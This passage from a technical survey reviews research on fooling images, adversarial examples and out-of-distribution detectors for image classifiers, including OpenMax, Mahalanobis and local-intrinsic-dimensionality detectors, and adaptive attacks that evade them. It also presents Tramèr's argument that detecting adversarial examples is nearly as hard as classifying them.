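In the earlier ten-class example, a typical photograph of a dog scores 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for the rest, because dogs look somewhat like cats. A fooling image scores 5 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 94% for the fooling image and 84% for the photograph. But real dogs rarely produce the fooling image's pattern of scores, so its F for "dog" could be 1. OpenMax would then cut the dog score from 5 to 0.5 and give the other 4.5 to "unknown", which would win with 89%. For the photograph, F is about 0 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and "dog"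 still wins with 88%. Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to reject most fooling images in this way, because whoever makes one raises the score of a single class without adjusting the scores of related classes.

They tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures, 15,000 pictures from 360 classes that ImageNet's organizers had dropped, and 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly (4.3 percentage points) than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more (12.3 points) than the plain network. It was better at rejecting fooling images than real objects of unknown classes, which can look very much like objects of a known class. For example, it mistook a subway train for a streetcar.

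The gains are real but moderate, and the fooling images have an important limitation as a test of OpenMax. Nguyen and colleagues made them to fool networks with a softmax, before OpenMax existed, so nobody had tried to design them to get past OpenMax.

Bendale and Boult left adversarial examples out of the experiment. They explained that the result would depend mostly on which ones they chose to generate, and they knew of "no meaningful distribution" to draw from. The same difficulty may lie behind Hendrycks and Gimpel's footnote a year later. Bendale and Boult did discuss individual cases. OpenMax rejected an image of a hammerhead shark altered to pass for a scuba diver, and it recognized the shark again after some blurring. They expected it to miss a hammerhead altered to pass for a great white, since the two have similar score patterns. Even so, they wrote that OpenMax would "generally"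 reject adversarial images, because an attacker would also have to get the scores of 999 other classes right.

### An attack aimed at the class means

Boult's own laboratory tested that expectation. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, compared GoogLeNet with its usual softmax and with OpenMax. Their attack chooses a target list of scores, t, and changes the image x step by step to reduce

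$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert t - z(x) \rVert^2.$$

They used two kinds of target. The first was a score of 100 for the desired class and −100 for every other, as an ordinary attack on a classifier might use. The second was the desired class's mean activation vector, which OpenMax compares images with. They started from eight photographs, two of Nguyen and colleagues' CPPN patterns and two images of random noise, and tried to turn each into every other class. Before the attack, OpenMax had correctly rejected all four unrecognizable images, the CPPN patterns and the noise.

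| Starting images | Softmax, ordinary target | OpenMax, ordinary target | OpenMax, class mean as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight photographs | 99.3–100% | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |
| Two CPPN patterns | 99.6–99.9% | 72.9–81.8% | 94.7–98.2% |
| Two noise images | 99.0–99.9% | 75.3–79.3% | 95.1–95.6% |

The figures are the shares of attempts that reached the desired class. OpenMax partly resisted the ordinary attack, since extreme scores lie far from any class mean, but it lost this advantage once the attack aimed at the means. The attacker did not need more visible changes to fool OpenMax, either. Rozsa and colleagues measured how similar the altered images looked to the originals and found no significant difference between softmax and OpenMax under this attack (p = 0.741).

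The experiment was small, with twelve starting images and one network. Rozsa and colleagues also left out OpenMax's confidence threshold and stopped each attack as soon as the label changed, so some successes were weak. For example, a stingray was classified as a "goldfish" with only 28.9% confidence, which a threshold might have rejected. Still, this adaptive attack undercut the argument that an attacker would struggle to get 999 other scores right, because the class mean supplies them all. The rows for patterns and noise also show the effect of adversarial OOD inputs, which neither field routinely tested at the time.

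By 2020, few could expect an open set method to provide adversarial robustness without help. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) had concluded that adversarial examples remained "a serious challenge" for the field. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) attacked a network trained to recognize six of the CIFAR-10 classes, and its AUROC for detecting unknown classes fell from 81.2% to 51.5%, almost chance. Their system kept an OpenMax layer but trained the network beneath it on adversarial examples, and it reached 79.1% under attack.

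### Who kept working on fooling images

Open set researchers came to treat fooling images as inputs they could reject, and left adversarial examples to other researchers. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, list the two separately. They write that most open set studies omit adversarial examples because the difficulty depends on how close the target class is, which is essentially the reason Bendale and Boult gave.

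Papers on OOD detection used fooling images mainly as motivation. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, cites them in its introduction as evidence that networks are overconfident. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested their baseline on random noise that was not optimized to fool the classifier.

Researchers on adversarial robustness did more of the later work on optimized fooling images, under new names. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes "non-examples", noise adjusted by gradient ascent until a network is about 100% confident in a class. According to the paper, a robust network should either stay unconfident or become confident only once the noise resembles the class. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) calls such images "distal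 adversarials" and reports that they are easy to find even for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, then the leading defense on MNIST. As a remedy, it proposes a classifier built from generative models, close to what Nguyen and colleagues had suggested.

These were side experiments in papers about adversarial examples, and large-scale work remained rare. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) describe the behavior of modern networks on unrecognizable inputs as largely unexplored. According to them, only one earlier fooling attack, by Nguyen and colleagues, had worked on ImageNet. The attack in *SPOOF* starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen color value at a time and keeps the change if the network's confidence in the desired class rises. With under 4% of the pixels changed, the median confidence reached 97% on AlexNet, 98% on ResNet-50 and 99.6% on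 ViT-B/16, a newer type of network called a transformer. ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the retraining experiment with a 1,001st class. With three times as many attempts, their attack still reached at least 97% on all three retrained networks. The CPPN attack, which retraining had largely stopped in 2014, fell only from 91% to 84% on AlexNet. However, they retrained only the final layer of each network, which may account for much of the difference.

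## Whether adversarial examples can be detected as abnormal inputs

Ideally, a system would classify an adversarial example correctly. Classifiers that could do this under attack proved hard to build, and by 2016 several research groups were trying to detect adversarial examples instead. Their reasoning, had it held, would have turned adversarial examples into a special case of OOD detection:

1. Adversarial examples lie off the distribution of the training data.
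2. A detector can measure how far an input lies from that distribution.
3. Therefore, a detector that rejects abnormal inputs will reject adversarial examples along with house numbers.

In this argument, "distribution" means the distribution of exact pixel values. This is stricter than the definitions above, under which a slightly perturbed picture of a dog stays in-distribution because it still shows a dog. A camera would be very unlikely to produce a picture of a dog overlaid with a faint pattern that happens to mislead a network, so p(x) could be far lower for the perturbed picture than for the original.

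Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) made the boldest version of the claim in *PixelDefend*, arguing that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because of covariate shift, meaning that the inputs come from a different distribution while the correct labels follow the same rule. They compared this to training a classifier on MNIST digits and testing it on SVHN house numbers. To estimate p(x), the likelihood of a picture, they trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. This network predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole picture. Attacks that changed pixels by about 3% typically lowered the likelihood by several orders of magnitude, even though the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

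In one of their controls, random noise of the same size also moved pictures off the training distribution but harmed the classifier's accuracy much less. Low likelihood therefore can't fully explain why adversarial examples fool classifiers, although it might still be a useful warning sign.

### Signals in the pixels and in the network

The separate paper that Hendrycks and Gimpel mentioned in the footnote to their OOD baseline looked for such a sign in the pixels. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), they used principal component analysis, which describes pictures by the directions in which they vary:

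1. Find the directions in which the training pictures vary, and rank them from the most variation to the least. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them and an MNIST digit has 784.
2. Describe a new picture by one coefficient per direction, divided by the typical size of that coefficient in the training data.
3. Compute the variance of the lowest-ranked coefficients, from the 2,500th onwards for CIFAR-10 and from the 700th for MNIST. A high variance suggests an adversarial image.

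This variance separated clean images from single-step adversarial images with an AUROC of 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Against iterative attacks, the AUROC was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried their OOD score on adversarial images. If an attacker stops as soon as the network is about 50% confident in the wrong class, the softmax output can be used to detect the image, because the network is usually more than 50% confident on clean images. An attacker can avoid this by continuing until the softmax output looks typical. In their test on CIFAR-10, this worked for 83% of images, but the average size of the change, measured as Euclidean distance, rose from 0.43 to 1.38. They hoped that an attacker who had to evade several detectors at once would have to make conspicuous changes.

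They also tried to evade the principal-component detector. Their modified attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. They still warned that "future ad-hoc attacks may completely bypass" their detectors.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, looked inside the network instead. They assumed that natural pictures lie on a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pictures, and that adversarial perturbations push a picture off it. Their first measure was a kernel density. For a picture x that the network assigns to class t, it compares the features φ(x) in the last hidden layer with those of the training pictures of that class:

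$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the network classifies a perturbed picture of a dog as a cat, K is high only if the picture's features resemble those of real cats. The width σ sets how quickly a training picture's contribution to K shrinks with distance.

Feinman and colleagues foresaw that an adversarial example might lie in a "pocket" close to the training data of the wrong class, where the density would look normal. They therefore also ran the network 50 times with random neurons switched off (dropout) and measured how much its answers varied.

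Each measure could detect adversarial images that the other missed. When an iterative attack continued well past the point where the label changed, only 4% of the CIFAR-10 images it produced had more variable answers than their originals, but 98.8% had a lower density. Combining the measures gave an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. This test was harder than the one in 2016 because the detector also had to accept images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes.

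### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the principal-component detector and both of Feinman's measures. They considered three levels of attacker knowledge. An unaware attacker targets the classifier and does not know there is a detector. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has to develop the attack on a copy trained on other data. A fully informed attacker also knows the detector's parameters.

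For each detector, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest changes that would give a picture a chosen wrong label and get it past the detector. If the detector helps, the attacker should fail or should have to change the picture much more. The table gives results for four of the detectors, with the average Euclidean size of the change before and after the detector was added:

| Detector | Data | Unaware attacker | Change needed by a fully informed attacker |
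|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | Detector catches 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Second network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | Detector catches 81%, but also rejects 28% of clean pictures | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | Detector works | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout variation | MNIST | Detector catches 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Dropout variation | CIFAR-10 | Detector catches 95% | About five times larger, at 1.1 |

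The extra class resembles the one Nguyen and colleagues had tried against fooling images, and it failed in a similar way. It caught nearly every adversarial digit from an attacker who was unaware of it, but an informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than the unprotected network required. A partly informed attacker succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 4% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network under the same conditions.

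All ten detectors failed against an informed attacker, but some were harder to evade than others. On MNIST, evading the kernel density detector required changes large enough to begin to be visible. On CIFAR-10, the changes needed to evade each detector remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout variation the only detector that was "not completely broken", because it made their fully informed attack almost as hard as fooling a network whose parameters the attacker does not know.

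Carlini and Wagner explained that the principal-component detector was measuring changes to the blank borders of MNIST images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28-by-28 grid, and the pixels around the border are almost always exactly zero. The lowest-ranked components consist mostly of these border pixels, and the last 74 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. Dividing a coefficient by its typical size therefore turns even a trace of gray at the border into an enormous number. This probably explains why Hendrycks and Gimpel found every MNIST image from a single-step attack more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. An attacker can avoid this effect by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, Carlini and Wagner saw no detectable difference between clean images and the adversarial images from their stronger attack.

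Kernel density had a different problem on CIFAR-10, where adversarial examples did not consistently have a lower density than the original images. In experiments by Feinman and colleagues, about 92% of adversarial examples from one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks had a lower density than their originals. Carlini and Wagner used a different network and a version of the attack that minimizes Euclidean distance, and found that 80% had a higher density. Neither attack targeted the detector. Whether adversarial examples had low density apparently depended on the attack and the network.

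One of the ten detectors came close to directly testing the claim that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than natural inputs. It checks whether two sets of pictures come from the same distribution, which should be much easier than judging a single picture. Its statistical test, maximum mean discrepancy, can in theory find any difference between two distributions, although researchers use an approximation in practice. The test found no significant difference between adversarial and natural pictures with 100 adversarial digits, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

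Wagner and Soto had criticized intrusion detection researchers for similar testing fifteen years earlier. Carlini and Wagner now asked researchers who proposed detectors to use strong attacks, show that an attacker who knows about the detector fails, and test on more than MNIST. They also wanted detection rates reported at a false alarm rate of 1%, because a detector that catches most attacks is of little use if it rejects a quarter of the clean pictures. Most of the papers they examined had not followed these recommendations.

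### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The next prominent detector was an attempt to answer this criticism. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that density was the wrong quantity to measure, because two points can have equally dense surroundings while their neighbors are arranged quite differently. They wanted to measure the number of dimensions in which those neighbors spread out.

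Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbors if the data lie along a line, quadruples it on a flat surface and multiplies it by eight in a solid. The number of dimensions can therefore be estimated from how quickly neighbors accumulate. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbors, the estimate is

$$\frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}.$$

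Four neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated dimensionality of about 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, most of the neighbors are near the outer edge, and the estimate rises to about 8.5.

Natural pictures vary in comparatively few ways, but an attacker can change a picture in any of thousands of directions, so Ma and colleagues expected higher dimensionality around adversarial examples. They computed it at every layer of the network and trained a simple classifier on the results. Against the strongest attack they tried, the classifier's AUROC was 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. A classifier trained in the same way on Feinman's combined measures reached 95.4%, 93.8% and 90.7%.

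They also attacked their own detector by adding its dimensionality score to the quantity the attack minimized. The attack never got past the full detector on the 1,000 pictures tested from each dataset. They said their main goal was to describe adversarial examples, and cautioned that a pure defense would require stronger assumptions about the attacker.

Within a month, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported a much simpler way around the detector. The attacker doesn't need to know that it exists and only has to keep changing the picture until the classifier strongly favors the wrong class. The detector missed these high-confidence adversarial examples.

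Training on such examples did not solve the problem. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, trained each detector on the same attack and confidence setting used to test it, which should favor the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of the lowest-confidence examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 43% at a higher setting. When the training data mixed confidence settings, it always caught less than 45%. On high-confidence MNIST examples made for a different network, one attack fooled the classifier about 98% of the time, but the detector caught only 31% of that attack's examples.

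These failures show why Ma and colleagues' own attack was weak evidence that their detector was robust. Like Hendrycks and Gimpel before them, they had tried one way of evading their detector and found that it failed, but someone else then found another that worked.

### Which premise failed

The PixelCNN gives the clearest test because it estimates p(x) directly. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set a likelihood threshold that rejected 1% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the detector caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attacker unaware of it. They then changed the attack to raise the picture's likelihood while fooling the classifier. The detector caught 0% of the new examples, which had higher likelihoods under the PixelCNN than the natural pictures they came from.

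So the claim that a detector can measure abnormality failed once attackers knew what the detector measured. An attack designed only to fool the classifier is not designed to keep p(x) high. The harmful changes it finds within the budget happen to be improbable, so a detector can learn to recognize them. But a defense has to work for every harmful change within the budget, and an attacker who knows how the detector works can search for changes that look normal.

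Whether adversarial examples lie off the training distribution is harder to settle, because nobody can compute the true p(x), but the broad version of the claim looks doubtful. Athalye and colleagues studied a defense that replaces each MNIST image with the closest one a generative network can produce, which is meant to return it to the natural distribution. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of this defense would leave unchanged. The generator, like the PixelCNN, only approximates the distribution, but a working detector would also have to rely on an approximation.

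Song and colleagues' defense depended on the same reasoning. It replaced each picture with a nearby one that had a higher PixelCNN likelihood before classifying it. They reported that this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70% against the strongest attack they tried. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the entire system, its accuracy fell to 9%.

None of this shows that a detector must fail on ordinary OOD inputs, which do not change in response to the detector.

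### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Breaking existing detectors could not prove that the next one would fail. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gave a more general argument by proving that anyone with a robust detector could, given unlimited computing time, turn it into a robust classifier for perturbations half as large.

The detector in this theorem either names a class or rejects the input. It is robust on a picture x of class y if

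$$f_{\mathrm{det}}(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\mathrm{det}}(x+\delta) \in \{y, \text{reject}\} \;\text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

In other words, it must classify the original correctly, and it may either reject or correctly classify any perturbed version. The classifier built from it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the picture. If it names a class, give that answer.
2. If it rejects the picture, search within a distance of ε/2 for another picture that it accepts.
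3. Give the class that the detector names for that picture. If there is no such picture, guess.

A simple case with ε = 8 shows why this works. In this example, all pictures lie on a line, with the original dog at 0. An attacker moves the dog to 4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches the pictures within 4 of the input, from 0 to 8. Every picture in this range is within 8 of the original, so the detector either rejects it or calls it a dog. The range includes the original, which the detector accepts, so the search finds at least one accepted picture, and the answer is "dog" whichever one it finds. If the attacker could move the dog to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9, and the picture at 9 might get any label.

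The same rule applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group but correct only one.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and each can usually take nine values within a distance of 4/255. That gives up to 9³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Gradient methods can search faster, but they aren't guaranteed to find an accepted picture.

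Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 yields a detector that is robust up to ε, though this again requires an impractical search. The detector rejects an input if the classifier would give any picture within ε/2 a different label. It therefore also rejects clean pictures on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on clean pictures falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

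Tramèr used the theorem as a plausibility check. Suppose somebody claims a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. This implies a classifier, however slow, with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best classifier of the time trained without extra data reached about 79%. He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers better than any then known. Four of the 12 appear below:

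| Detector | Data | Detection budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (Euclidean) | At least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis detector | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel value | At least 81% | 59% |
| Low-ranked principal components | ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel value | At least 76% | 30% |

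The last row is a loose comparison, since Hendrycks and Gimpel used Tiny-ImageNet and the best known classifier was trained on the full ImageNet. Many of the researchers who built the detectors had also tested them only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as if they covered every attack within the budget. Some of the researchers had not meant to claim that much. Ma and colleagues, for example, had said they were not proposing a pure defense.

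Some detection claims were implausible even after tests against attackers who knew about the detector. One detector from 2021 reportedly missed at most 5% of such attacks on MNIST, with a false alarm rate of at most 20%, when the attacker could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.9. On average, a digit is closer than that to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another, and no detector could identify the result as abnormal.

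The check does not prove that these detectors fail, because unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely, since the amount of training data seems to limit robustness, and his construction uses no more data than the detector did. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is achieving this on new ones. The few results with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem well. A classifier with a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 implies a detector with at least 39% at 8/255, and the best practical detector with such a guarantee reached 37%.

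The theorem does not apply to images of house numbers, because it relies on recovering the correct class of a perturbed input, and a house number belongs to none of the ten classes. Detecting adversarial examples is a slightly easier version of classifying them, but a better classifier of dogs and trucks cannot replace an OOD detector.

### What changed in each field, and newer detectors

Robustness researchers became suspicious of detection. Athalye and colleagues wrote that every proposed defense should include an attempted adaptive attack. By 2021, Tramèr considered adversarial training the only empirical defense that had lasted, and asked whether detection and classification should still be studied as separate tasks. Despite the doubts about detectors, the idea that adversarial examples lie outside the data distribution remained in use. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*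 (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) offers it as one explanation of why adversarial examples work, and compares them to optical illusions, which also exploit unnatural inputs.

OOD researchers had less to reconsider, because their usual tests contained no inputs designed to evade the detector. A year after Carlini and Wagner's paper, the Mahalanobis detector was proposed as a single method for detecting both OOD inputs and adversarial examples.

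Researchers keep proposing new detectors for adversarial examples, which look for abnormality in many places. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) covers one part of an image at a time and flags the image if the classifier's output is unstable. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses features of the image, and cites Tramèr as well as Carlini and Wagner. *AdvScan* (2026) monitors the hardware's power consumption while the network runs. *GraphRectify* (2026) addresses the more practical problem of transferring a detector from one network to another.

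Some of this work also tries again to combine several detection problems. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies a detector for hidden backdoors in networks to adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC is 98.2% for PGD and 97.2% for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but only 88.0% for the single-step attack that was easiest to detect in 2016. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses one method for both AI-generated content and adversarial examples, on the grounds that even small perturbations can produce abnormal patterns in a network's features. Earlier work relied on the same argument, and the four attacks the paper tests on CIFAR-10 all date from 2016 or earlier.

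Carlini and Wagner would expect a detector to score well on standard attacks when the attacker doesn't know about it, so high scores are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who does. Tramèr's result also applies to detectors that measure something other than pixels or features, as long as the measurement depends only on the input. For example, a detector based on power consumption that was robust at 8/255 would imply an equally robust classifier at 4/255.

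## Methods meant to handle both kinds of input

Unified robustness is appealing because one defense against both adversarial examples and ordinary OOD inputs takes fewer resources to run and is easier to maintain than two. Karunanayake and colleagues also expect the two kinds of input to share enough that work on one could help with the other. OOD researchers had already borrowed a technique from adversarial attacks on classifiers before anyone tested a detector on both kinds of input.

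### An attack step in reverse

ODIN, the detector that Shiyu Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes the step of a single-step attack in the opposite direction:

1. Find the class ŷ that the classifier predicts for the picture.
2. Move every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that makes ŷ more likely.
3. Run the classifier on the altered picture and use its confidence as the OOD score.

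In symbols, step 2 is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x; T)\right).$$

ODIN does this to every picture, ID or OOD. The step tends to raise the model's confidence more on ID pictures than on OOD pictures, so their scores move further apart.

The T in the formula is a temperature. ODIN divides all the class scores by T before applying the softmax, and T can be as high as 1,000. At T = 1,000, a picture that scores 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes gets a confidence of 10.04% instead of 84%. This number is useless as a probability, but detection only requires ranking pictures correctly. At high temperatures, the ranking depends almost entirely on how far the top class score lies above the average of all ten.

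PRO, a detector that Wenxi Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the pixels to lower confidence, the opposite of what ODIN does. It uses the lowest confidence it can find near the original picture as the score, on the expectation that confidence falls more easily for OOD pictures. ODIN and PRO can both work because each measures how confidence responds to small changes, and this response tends to differ between ID and OOD pictures. Neither method assumes an opponent, since the detector itself alters the picture after receiving it.

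### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector, which uses the internal features φ(x) of an existing classifier. Lee and colleagues complained that most earlier work had evaluated detectors on either OOD inputs or adversarial examples, but not both. To their knowledge, "no universal detector is known to work well on both tasks".

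Its first ingredient is the average of the features over the training pictures of each class c:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \varphi(x_i).$$

The second is a covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how the features vary together. All classes share one matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (\varphi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\varphi(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}.$$

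The score of a new picture is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c).$$

A deviation adds more to this distance if the training data rarely deviate that way. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.01 around the class means. A picture that differs from the average dog by 1 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 1/4. If it differs by 1 in only the second feature, the squared distance is 1/0.01, or 100. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance is 1 in both cases.

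Lee and colleagues justified the score with a calculation. Assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and the shared covariance Σ, and that all classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(c \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\varphi(x) - \tfrac12\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c\right),$$

which is a softmax over linear functions of the features, exactly what the last layer of a classifier computes. The term φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x) has dropped out because it is the same for every class. Softmax confidence therefore ignores it, while the Mahalanobis score keeps it, and it grows as the features move far from everything in the training data.

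The calculation shows that Gaussian features would lead to a softmax classifier, but it does not prove the converse. The paper says only that a softmax classifier might have Gaussian features. Experiments gave this some support, since assigning each picture to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and SVHN.

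Two additions improved the score. One was ODIN's trick, with the pixels moved to raise M(x) instead of the softmax confidence. The other was to compute a score at several depths in the network, each with its own class means and covariance, and add them up:

$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, M_\ell(x).$$

Logistic regression, a standard method for telling two groups apart, set the weights α using examples of normal and abnormal pictures. If the features at some depth didn't help separate the two, their weight could shrink to nearly zero.

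The table shows what each part contributed for a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN pictures as the OOD inputs. The middle column gives the percentage of SVHN pictures that the detector rejected when it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures (100% minus the FPR95).

| Detector | House numbers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
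| Mahalanobis score alone | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With altered pixels | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With both additions | 96.4% | 99.1% |

On its own, the new score did much worse than ODIN. It outperformed ODIN once it also used the reversed attack step, so part of its success on OOD inputs came from a technique taken from adversarial research.

For adversarial examples, the main rival was the local intrinsic dimensionality detector of Ma and colleagues. Lee and colleagues used four attacks, which reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet from 93.7% to between 0% and 24%. These are the AUROCs for telling the attacked pictures from clean ones:

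| Attack | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, tuned only on the single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Iterative | 96.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 88.5% | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 82.2% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

The largest gain was against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also made the smallest changes to the pictures, on average about a third as large as those of the single-step attack. (The paper's introduction describes this gain as a rise in the detection rate from 82.9% to 95.8%, but its results table lists the figures as AUROCs.)

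### One recipe, several detectors

Lee and colleagues use the same "unified" method for both problems, but they tune the detector separately for each. For the OOD figures above, they chose the layer weights and the size of the pixel step using 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 1,000 pictures from the OOD dataset being tested. For adversarial examples, they chose both settings again using examples of the attack. Karunanayake and colleagues likewise distinguish methods that need different parameters for each problem from fully unified ones. A system that expects both kinds of input would have to run two versions of the detector, which would lose much of the promised simplicity.

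Lee's group also tested a detector that comes closer to being universal. They tuned the OOD detector on clean pictures and single-step adversarial examples, without any OOD pictures. The table gives the share of OOD pictures rejected, again for a ResNet and with 95% of ID pictures accepted. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Training data and OOD data | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD pictures | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial examples | ODIN, tuned on adversarial examples | Softmax confidence |
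|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% | 40.3% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% | 70.0% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 12.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 31.6% | 18.8% |

A detector trained only on adversarial examples still rejected three quarters of the house numbers, more than twice as many as softmax confidence did, so some of what it learned carried over to OOD detection. But the transfer was unreliable, and on CIFAR-100 the detector accepted more than half of the house numbers. The results also show how much ODIN depended on seeing OOD data in advance. Without that data, it rejected fewer house numbers than softmax confidence did on CIFAR-100.

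### What the attackers knew

None of the four attacks was designed to evade the detector. The paper's supplement gives formulas for three of them, and each targets only the classifier's loss, with no term for the Mahalanobis score. The fourth, DeepFool, searches for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, also without using the detector. In the terms Carlini and Wagner had set out a year earlier, these attacks represented an attacker unaware of the defense. Lee and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's paper on the ten broken detectors as the source of an attack, but they did not follow its advice to test against an attacker who knows about the defense.

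Their high AUROCs are therefore weak evidence of security. This detector's failure of Tramèr's plausibility check is another reason for doubt. Karunanayake and colleagues describe a later attack, by Kaya and colleagues, that changes a picture so that its features resemble those of normal pictures at every layer. It evaded four detectors of adversarial examples, and combining layers offers little protection against an attacker who can match all of them. A single gradient step against the score also lowered its AUROC on OOD inputs by about 57%.

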